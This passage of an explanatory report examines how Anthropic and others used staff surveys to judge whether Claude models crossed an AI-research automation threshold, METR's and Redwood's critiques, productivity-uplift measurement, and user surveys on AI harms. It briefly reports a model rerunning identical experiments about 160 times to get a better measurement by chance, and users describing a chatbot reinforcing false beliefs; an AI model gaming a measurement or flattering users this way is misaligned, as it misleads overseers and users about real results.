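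The system card includes the first answers, so readers can judge the follow-ups. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, begins its summary of the survey with "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and doesn't mention that five had first answered differently. The system card describes the model as in a "gray zone", with an unclear margin to the threshold, while the risk report describes it as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. The two descriptions are compatible, because fully automating that research is harder than replacing one junior researcher, but someone who read only the risk report would have had little idea how uncertain Anthropic was about the question the survey asked.

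### METR's objections

METR (2026) published its review in May 2026, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. The review has two versions. One assesses the risk report as METR received it, and the other assumes certain corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR rated an issue "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion and "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim. It would have rated a problem "critical" if it was likely to affect the conclusion, but found none.

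| METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was a chance of under 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant |
| One respondent never directly answered but was counted as a "no" | Significant (original version only) |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| The report gives no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
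| The survey's title and headings may have encouraged answers that ruled the threshold out | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| Only sixteen people responded | Minor |
| The report left out that the improvements in scaffolding were to be "modest" | Minor (original version only) |

The clearest error is in how Anthropic counted a missing answer. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, but "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to discard the person's first answer, but not to count it as a "no". METR suggested saying that, after the follow-ups, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

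The most damaging objection is the one about the survey's lowest answer. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher had to tick the same box as someone who thought there was a 45% chance. Anthropic wanted to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and a 45% chance of an ability that might lead to one would not support that conclusion. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

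Mowshowitz made a similar criticism three months earlier, arguing that even a 10% chance should count as reaching the threshold, because a safety test has to rule an ability out, not just find it unlikely. The 10% cut-off is debatable, since treating every slight possibility as a crossing would trigger safeguards for models that don't need them. But to use a cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%, a developer would need to have asked a question that distinguished between those probabilities.

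METR based its doubts about calibration on its own randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. (People are well calibrated if things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.) It especially doubted that staff could judge the most a model might do with better scaffolding when they had not used the model for long. The chip-code test, in which a new scaffold more than doubled the model's performance, shows why this is difficult. Mowshowitz hoped that everyone surveyed knew about that scaffold, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether they did.

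Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being its name for the next level of safeguards, and told staff at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs in ruling the threshold "out or in". METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the purpose, but thought that the title and opening might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the threshold out. The opening was neutral between the two results, but the heading above the main question implied that the model would lack some of a junior researcher's abilities, because it asked about those "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". This is a sensible way to collect a list of weaknesses, but a poor introduction to a question about whether the model could do the job.

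METR may have been too lenient about the missing word "modest". The question on the form covered only modest improvements to scaffolding and tools, while the risk report's summary could be read as covering any improvement Anthropic might make in three months. According to the system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with "sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". Someone could believe that and still honestly answer "unlikely" to the question about modest improvements. If so, the result of 0 out of 16 does not cover what a determined effort to improve the scaffolding could have achieved.

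Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up progress enough to cause the harms Anthropic was worried about. Second, Anthropic used the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing explicitly that AI research would be automated earlier. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence. It was "uncertain" whether the absence of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

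METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. Information that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped but was not enough. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report.

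The outside evidence is persuasive about what the public could do with the model, but less informative about what Anthropic could have done with its own experimental scaffolding. The months of public use also came after the release, so they support Anthropic's conclusion but don't show that it had enough evidence when it made the decision. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in February that the release was correct but that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

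### What sixteen answers can establish

The usual margin-of-error formula does not work for a result of 0 out of 16, because it gives a margin of zero, which would mean that sixteen people were enough to be certain about the whole staff. An exact interval avoids this by including every true share that could plausibly have produced the result.

Suppose that a share p of all Anthropic's technical staff would say "yes". The chance that sixteen people picked at random would all say "no" is (1 − p)¹⁶. That chance falls to 2.5% when

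p = 1 − 0.025^(1/16) = 0.206

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 21%. For 5 out of 16, the lower limit is the share at which five or more yes answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which five or fewer would. The table gives the results for different ways of counting the answers.

| Way of counting | Yes answers | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
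| First answers | 5 of 16 | 11% to 59% |
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 of 16 | 0 to 21% |
| Leaving out the person who never directly answered | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| Counting that person as a "yes" | 1 of 16 | 0.2% to 30% |

The follow-ups make a large difference, but the missing answer matters little unless it was really a "yes". These intervals all understate the uncertainty, because Anthropic did not pick the sixteen people at random.

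These figures estimate the share of staff who would give a certain answer, not the probability that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. The result would be 0 out of 16 whether everyone at Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher or only a 1% chance.

The answers put limits on the average probability the respondents had in mind. For the first answers, that average could have been between 22% and 66%. The minimum counts the eleven "unlikely" answers as 0%, the three "likely" ones as 50% and the two "already possible" ones as 100%. The maximum raises the "unlikely" answers to 50% and the "likely" ones to 100%. After the follow-ups, the average could have been between zero and just under 50%, ignoring the missing answer. Neither range establishes that the probability was "very low", and the staff's average opinion could be wrong.

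METR was therefore right to treat the answer options as a bigger problem than the small sample. If Anthropic had surveyed 1,600 people and all of them had ticked "under 50%", the upper limit on the share saying "yes" would have fallen to 0.2%, but the average probability could still have been just under 50%.

A unanimous "no" could be strong evidence if staff were good at recognizing a model that met the threshold. If the model did meet it and each person independently had a 30% chance of noticing, all sixteen would miss it only 0.3% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, they would all miss it 19% of the time. The survey doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, and colleagues who share tools and opinions are likely to make the same mistakes. The staff were also unanimous only after Anthropic had talked to five of them.

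The system card describes the question as being about research in each person's own area, so the five initial yes answers could instead mean that the model was close to replacing junior researchers in some parts of the company but not in others. That would fall short of full automation of the role, but it would be a more worrying result than 0 out of 16.

The staff survey has some of the Oregon payday survey's defects and lacks some of its strengths. Both headline results depend on a few people, with a net change of 23 answers in Oregon and the revised answers of five staff at Anthropic. In both cases the sponsor's side had a list of suitable people, and outsiders could not see the full questionnaire. But the Oregon survey drew names at random and had a comparison group, while Anthropic chose its respondents and had no comparison group. Anthropic was open about designing, running and writing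 up its survey itself, whereas Zinman's paper leaves unclear who wrote the questions. Zinman's revised paper left out the late-bill result that favored the cap, and Anthropic's risk report similarly left out the five employees' first answers, although the fuller accounts remained public.

### Later surveys and a new threshold

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released in April 2026 to selected partners but not to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the raw results.

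| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Likely, or a 50% chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Exact 95% interval | 11% to 59% | 10% to 53% |
| Follow-up | All five | None |

Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would go down if it talked to the respondents, as they had before, but that it had not done so this time. Publishing the first answers unchanged was an improvement. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections two weeks before the system card came out, though neither organization describes the change as a response to them. Anthropic still considered only misunderstandings that would have raised the numbers, but some of the other thirteen people might have changed their minds too.

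The two results are oddly similar. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, yet a slightly smaller share of staff thought it could replace a junior researcher. Staff may have raised their standards as they got used to better models, or Anthropic may have asked different people. The similarity could also be due to chance, because samples this small could miss a rise of 25 percentage points in the true share. Whatever the reason, the survey is not a reliable way to tell whether models are getting closer to the threshold.

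The answer also had fewer consequences by then, because Anthropic had adopted a new version of its policy in February that replaced AI R&D-4 with two other thresholds. The first covers models that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive systems, so that they could do serious damage if they pursued the wrong goals. Anthropic considers this threshold similar in spirit to the old one and believes that several of its past models would meet it. The second, on automated research, is crossed by a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

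Anthropic wrote that the survey was consistent with the view that Mythos Preview would not soon fit two years of progress into one. The survey is consistent with that view but is weak evidence for it. A model could double the pace of research by being extremely good at a few important tasks without being able to replace anyone, and asking about junior researchers would not reveal this. Anthropic considered this unlikely because so many people were already working to speed up AI progress, and thought such an ability would be obvious to its staff.

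A judgment by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, replaced the survey as the main evidence. The officer based it on talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgment to outsiders, and described reports from its own users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". This was a step back in one respect, because a survey produces a count that others can criticize.

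To support the judgment, Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. In one, a user had to correct four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving some code, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. The examples are good evidence that the model had weaknesses a junior researcher should not have. But Anthropic selected them to illustrate the model's limits, and they don't show how often it made such mistakes or how quickly better scaffolding could prevent them.

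Later system cards give less prominence to staff surveys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has sections on the model's shortcomings, examples of its use inside the company, its rate of improvement and METR's external testing, but none on a survey. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, which adds a measure called CoBench. Staff opinion may still have contributed to these assessments. Both cards conclude that the model is well below Anthropic's human engineers and describe METR's findings as consistent with this.

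Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research rose over the same period, from "very low" in February to "low" in September. A blog post about the second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in its view of this risk, partly because its best tests were saturated. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also reported signs that its models were getting better at automated research.

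According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Research speed is more relevant to the new threshold than whether a model could do a colleague's job, but it may be harder for staff to judge. They can watch a model attempt a junior researcher's work and see where it fails, but they have no way to observe how fast the company would have moved without AI.

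## Do technical staff judge AI's effect on their own work accurately?

Technical staff probably misjudge AI's effect on their work when they have to put a number on it. Anthropic's technical staff said AI made them about 1.5 times as productive in August 2025 and about four times as productive by April 2026. They are well placed to notice that the tools have improved, but to give a figure, they have to imagine doing the same work without AI. In an experiment that compared such estimates with measured times, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Staff's answers also depend heavily on what "productivity uplift" means, which surveys often leave unclear.

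### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 132 | Mean 1.5x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | Geometric mean about 4x |

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. It recruited 68 through posts on Slack and 64 by messaging 207 people directly. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that staff may have exaggerated its benefits because their answers were not anonymous.

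Anthropic could also compare the survey answers with its own records. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, its coding tool, merged pull requests (code changes accepted into a project) per engineer per day rose by 67%. Anthropic says this roughly corroborates the survey. The increase suggests that staff produced more, but a pull request can be anything from a trivial fix to a major feature. In the company's usage logs, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small improvements that people would typically put off.

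The sixteen staff who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher also estimated their own uplift. Anthropic reported answers from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without the 700% answer, the mean would be about 115%.

Anthropic reported that staff's answers for Mythos Preview varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×" compared with having no AI. METR describes the survey as a 130-person poll on Slack. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, which limits the effect of a few huge answers. Answers of 2, 2 and 16 have a median of 2, a geometric mean of 4 and an ordinary mean of 6.7. The 4x for Mythos Preview is therefore not directly comparable with the median of 2x for Opus 4.6. The geometric mean did rise between the two models, though, because it can never exceed the ordinary mean, which was 2.5x for Opus 4.6.

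In a podcast released in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models sped up the company's work as a whole by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The staff surveys closest to those dates gave much higher figures, 100% and 50% respectively. His guesses don't necessarily contradict the staff's, because he may have been talking about a different quantity.

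### How the same week can be 3x or 1.5x

Suppose an engineer spends a 40-hour week on meetings, a feature her team needs and a dashboard that would be nice to have. The last column of the table gives the value of each to her team, measured in hours of her usual work without AI.

| Task | Hours with AI | Hours for the same task without AI | Value in hours of usual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and planning | 16 | 16 | 16 |
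| Feature | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Dashboard | 8 | 72 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Uplift | | 3x | 1.5x |

The same tasks would take her 120 hours without AI, so her speed uplift is 3x. But without AI she would never have spent 72 of those hours on a dashboard worth only 12. She would have needed 60 hours to produce work of the same total value, so her value uplift is 1.5x.

Her manager might instead ask how many people like her, working without AI, the team would need to replace her. If each of them lost 10 hours a week to keeping the others informed and had 30 useful hours left, the team would need two people to do 60 hours' work. By that definition her uplift is 2x.

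The dashboard is a realistic example. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, and their examples included interactive data dashboards. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about all the tasks they now do, which would give 3x in this example. If the engineer counted only the tasks she would have done anyway, she would compare 48 hours without AI to 32 hours with it and get 1.5x.

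Value uplift can also be higher than speed uplift. If the dashboard revealed a fault that would have ruined a month of experiments, it would be worth far more than the time it took to build. METR still expects speed uplift to exceed value uplift in most cases, because AI makes some low-value work so quick that people start doing it.

### Redwood Research's objection to the fourfold figure

The safety research organization Redwood Research questioned the Mythos figure in a blog post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In the post's most literal reading, 4x means that having AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration" and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55x. If it were 4x, the post's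 forecast for AI that can automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

Someone could honestly report a fourfold speedup on coding even if their overall speedup were close to Redwood's figure. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at 4x speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours instead of eight, so the uplift is 2.5x. But if coding took four hours of an eight-hour day before AI, a fourfold speedup would cut it to one hour. The day's work would then take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6x.

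The definition matters for safety because one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research uses a simple formula to relate the two:

pace of progress = ⅔ × L^a + ⅓

*L* is how many times faster staff work, and *a* is how much research depends on their labor rather than on computing power for experiments. The formula assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, and that computing power stays constant. Redwood's best guess for *a* is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

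| *a* | Pace if staff work 4x as fast | Speedup of staff needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.09x | 3.7x |

If the survey's 4x were true in this strict sense, Anthropic would have been close to the threshold, and possibly past it. But Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40x. In Redwood's formula, that implies an *a* of about 0.25, slightly below the plausible range. Redwood also raises the possibility that the survey's 4x means something much weaker than staff working four times as fast. In that case, Anthropic could be right that it was far from the threshold, but outsiders could learn little from the 4x figure.

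Anthropic has some evidence that its staff overestimate what AI contributes. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on positive claims, so it would have missed cases where staff gave the model too little credit.

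Redwood complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and asked for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic published more details in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Redwood added a note to the post welcoming them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, staff gave Mythos Preview almost even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks and better odds on well-defined ones.

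### When METR timed developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers estimated AI's effect on their speed before and after the trial.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
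| Forecast before the trial | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Belief after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so even the low end is a slight slowdown. METR estimates that the developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. They were judging work they had just finished, and their estimates had changed little from what they expected before they started.

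The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, which have improved greatly since early 2025. It is still useful evidence about self-perception, although it involved only 16 people. METR knows of no other study that has compared the same people's survey answers and experimental results on the same measure.

Anthropic responded to the trial in its 2025 survey report, pointing out that METR's explanations for the slowdown, such as large and complex codebases that the developers already knew well, describe the kind of work its own staff said they did not give to Claude. Its staff might therefore have been getting real gains by choosing tasks carefully. This is a good reason to expect that their actual uplift was higher than in METR's trial, but it doesn't make their estimates more trustworthy. METR's developers could also choose when to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, and they still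 misjudged the result.

METR began a second trial later in 2025. Developers returning from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. The trial probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to work without AI, and those were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most. In the first trial, developers completed tasks one at a time, so METR could not measure what they would gain from running several AI agents at once.

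In the first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x estimate for Mythos Preview would fall to 2.7x, still well above Redwood's 1.55x. Measuring value instead of speed could account for the rest of the gap, since it halved the uplift in the example of the engineer's week. This is a rough illustration, because nobody has measured whether people make larger or smaller errors with better tools.

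### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on value. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed to match the value of their last month's work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

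| Measure | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed | 3x |
| Value, by three questions | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value in March 2025, from memory | 1.3x |
| Value expected in March 2027 | 2.5x |

Respondents reported a larger effect on speed than on value, as METR had expected. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers, because someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value. But METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers, even though the same people answered both questions in the same survey. Wording can therefore move the median substantially even when a researcher has defined uplift carefully.

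The median of 1.3x for March 2025 is about what the developers in METR's first trial believed at that time, and METR notes that it is consistent with past self-reports. This agreement is little evidence that the median is accurate, because the developers in that trial were in fact slower with AI, and both groups could have made the same mistake.

The sample is also unlikely to be typical. METR found people through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, social media, and its staff's professional contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded. METR suspects respondents may have thought a lot about AI or had unusual views on it. It paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with less interest in the subject. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and these users reported higher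 gains.

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who answered at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted AI agents had. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two. It did not examine people with low answers in the same way, so it would not have noticed anyone who had underestimated their gains.

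### Why did METR's own staff report less?

METR's employees reported lower gains in value than any other subgroup. METR suggests that because its staff know about the gap between perceived and actual uplift, they may have given more accurate estimates, or they may have overcorrected. It also suggests that they may do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to the tasks that AI speeds up most.

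METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is plausible. But METR's best-known result is that developers overestimate AI's benefits, and its employees may be reluctant to give answers that seem to ignore that finding. An employer's past findings can influence its staff's answers even when it has no product to sell. The survey has no independent measure of how much AI helped anyone, so it can't distinguish between the four explanations.

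A separate METR study provides a partial record check, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR measured each person's time with the tool by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the measured time, depending on the person.

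METR also asked several of these staff how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, and every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. METR thinks it more likely that the model overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI than that its staff underestimated AI's effect. It treats the transcript figures as a rough upper limit on true uplift. Its method may also undercount time spent with AI, since twenty minutes spent reading code without typing may not be counted.

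Estimates based on the transcripts also depend partly on self-reports. METR tested the model's time estimates against 34 human ones, 26 of which were staff estimates of how long their own work would have taken. The model was usually within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, which is accurate enough to tell 1x from 10x but not 1.5x from 3x.

The study does provide better evidence of how much AI changes what people choose to do. One employee reviewed eight pieces of their work and judged that, without AI, they would have skipped the equivalent of 3.5 of them. That work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Measuring speed on this employee's tasks would therefore have included much work that AI made worth doing rather than simply sped up.

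### What staff can report and what needs measuring

Staff are more reliable when they describe what they do. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, their answers about how often they used Claude for different coding tasks roughly matched the company's usage logs. Staff can also explain why they don't trust AI with certain work, or report that some tasks take longer because they have to debug its code. A survey is a cheap and sensible way to collect this information, much of which logs would miss.

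Measuring how long the same work would have taken without AI requires an experiment. For future surveys, METR suggests asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. Its 2026 survey asked only a hypothetical question, and the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

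METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about value, since they see many people's work. Redwood would prefer to ask employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. Either group would probably give more consistent answers than a quick poll on Slack. But they would still have to guess what would have happened without AI, and those at an AI developer would be working for a company that benefits commercially from a high figure.

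Anthropic looks for faster progress across the company by combining its models' scores on many benchmarks into an index and tracking how fast it rises. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the timeline. The index can't show whether AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic concluded that human research had caused it, largely because it had interviewed the people involved and confirmed that AI had not helped them significantly. These researchers were also judging AI's effect on their own work, this time with a reason to understate it, because they got the credit for the advances. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the research details are sensitive.

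## What can developers' surveys of users and the public show about harm?

Developers' surveys can show what people fear from AI and which problems users describe when asked, but they are much less able to show how many people a particular product has harmed. Three of Anthropic's surveys had more than 10,000 respondents each, so chance error is small. But in two of them Anthropic asked about worries and expectations, and in the third it interviewed active Claude users about AI in general.

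OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closer to measuring harm from a named product. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of ChatGPT users with automated checks on their conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial.

| Study | Who took part | What it asked that was closest to harm |
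|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's user interviews | 80,508 people with Claude accounts | How AI might develop against their values |
| Anthropic's Public Record | 51,993 Americans from YouGov's panel | Which of 20 possible harms worried them |
| Sacher and colleagues | 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff | What they expected to happen to unemployment |
| Phang and colleagues | 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode | Whether they agreed with statements about their own use |
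| Fang and colleagues | 981 people assigned to use ChatGPT | How lonely and dependent they were, before and after |

### What Claude users told Claude

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic offered everyone with a Claude account an interview conducted by Claude. People from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had taken a step towards that. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".

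That last question is about the future, so someone who had followed bad medical advice from a chatbot could answer it fully without mentioning the advice. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into several. The most common concerns were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). Eleven percent raised loneliness, compulsive use or other effects on wellbeing, and 11% raised sycophancy, meaning that a chatbot agrees too readily and may encourage delusions. About 12% were concerned that AI was too restricted.

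Anthropic also had Claude search each full interview for five kinds of harm and separate people who had seen the harm firsthand from those who only expected it.

| Harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it firsthand | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings that proved illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |
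| Loss of work or income | 18% | 4% | 14% |

These are the survey's most useful figures on harm, but they are not rates of harm from Claude, because people talked about AI of every kind and Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products. "Firsthand" also includes seeing a harm happen to someone else. Educators, for example, were about three times as likely as the average respondent to have seen people lose thinking skills, presumably their students.

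The figures could also be too low, because they count only people who brought up a harm themselves. The 5% would not include someone who had grown dependent on a chatbot but talked only about using it for invoices. Asking directly about harm would probably have produced a higher number, as the list of issues did in the 2008 election survey.

Some of the quotations Anthropic published describe harm from Claude. One American user said that Claude had reinforced a false view of problems in the user's family. A user in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult period, and lost the friend. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these accounts. They are good evidence that such harm happens, but a few selected quotations can't show how often.

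The Decoder's *Claude survey*, a news article about the productivity findings from these interviews, pointed out that only volunteers with personal accounts took part, which left out people who use Claude through an employer's account. People whose employers require them to use AI may have more complaints than those who chose it. A translator who lost work to AI and never opened a Claude account would also be missing. The 4% who had seen economic harm firsthand therefore don't represent workers in general.

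The interviews are better suited to comparing groups of users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that users were more worried about losing their jobs if they worked in occupations more exposed to AI, were early in their careers, or reported the largest speedups from AI. These comparisons are all among Claude users, so the absence of non-users affects them less, but they would still mislead if worried people in some occupations were more likely to avoid Claude than worried people in others.

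### Why a list of current users misses harmed people

People who have a bad enough experience with a product often stop using it, so a survey of current users leaves them out, much as the payday trade body's 2013 poll left out borrowers who had not repaid. A made-up example shows how this can make a very large survey less accurate than a small one.

Suppose a million people have tried a chatbot and it harmed 10% of them. Of the 100,000 people it harmed, 60% stopped using it. Of the other 900,000, 20% stopped. That leaves 760,000 current users, of whom the chatbot harmed 40,000, or 5.3%.

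| Survey | Share harmed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random people who have ever tried the chatbot | 10% | ±2.6 points |
| 81,000 random current users | 5.3% | ±0.15 points |
| 81,000 current users, unharmed people twice as likely to reply | 2.7% | ±0.1 points |
| 81,000 current users, harmed people twice as likely to reply | 10% | ±0.2 points |

The estimate from the 81,000 randomly chosen current users is about half the true figure. The small survey would be that far off less than once in a thousand tries.

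In the last two rows, harmed users differ from the rest in how readily they reply. The result gets worse if contented users are keener to take part. If harmed users are keener to complain, the two errors can cancel, as they happen to in this example. An outsider who sees only the 81,000 answers can't tell which row applies, so it would be wrong to assume that a survey of users always understates harm.

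User surveys may even overstate dependence, because people who depend on a chatbot tend to keep using it, and to use it often. Someone who opens Claude every day almost certainly opened it during the week of Anthropic's survey and could have seen an invitation, while someone who opens it once a month had roughly a one-in-four chance of doing so. A survey like this is therefore more likely to miss people who followed bad advice and left than people who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

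*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 51% of American chatbot users had entirely abandoned a particular bot because it performed badly or inaccurately. Poor performance is not the same as harm, and many of these people presumably switched to another bot. But they would be missing from the abandoned product's list of active users, while a survey of the whole population could still reach them.

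The choice of respondents also seems to have affected how positive the results were about AI. Claude rated 67% of the people it interviewed as positive about AI, and at least 60% in every country. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of the American public that asked about AI in different ways. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. The percentages varied with the wording, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude rated most of the American users it interviewed as positive.

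### Worry about AI is a poor guide to harm

The Public Record mostly avoids this problem, because YouGov's panel includes people who don't use AI. YouGov interviewed Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. The most common worries were that AI would cause job loss (64%), leave people unable to think for themselves (56%) and spread misinformation (52%). For 17 of the 20 harms listed, most people said they were not worried, though at least a quarter were worried about each one.

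Anthropic found that 70% of people who did not use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of people who used it at work every day. Worry about dependence showed the same 16-point gap, 62% to 46%. A survey of daily users alone would have understated the public's worry. The figures don't show whether using AI reassures people or worried people avoid it, and Anthropic says several explanations may apply.

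These results don't measure how many people AI has harmed. A teacher who has watched students stop thinking for themselves and someone who has only read about it in the news could both say they were "somewhat worried". The question also covered AI in general, so a worried person might have been thinking of Claude, ChatGPT or a future system.

Anthropic tried to find out whether people who feared dependence were actually dependent by asking respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not. Anthropic concluded that dependence was so far mostly a fear about the future.

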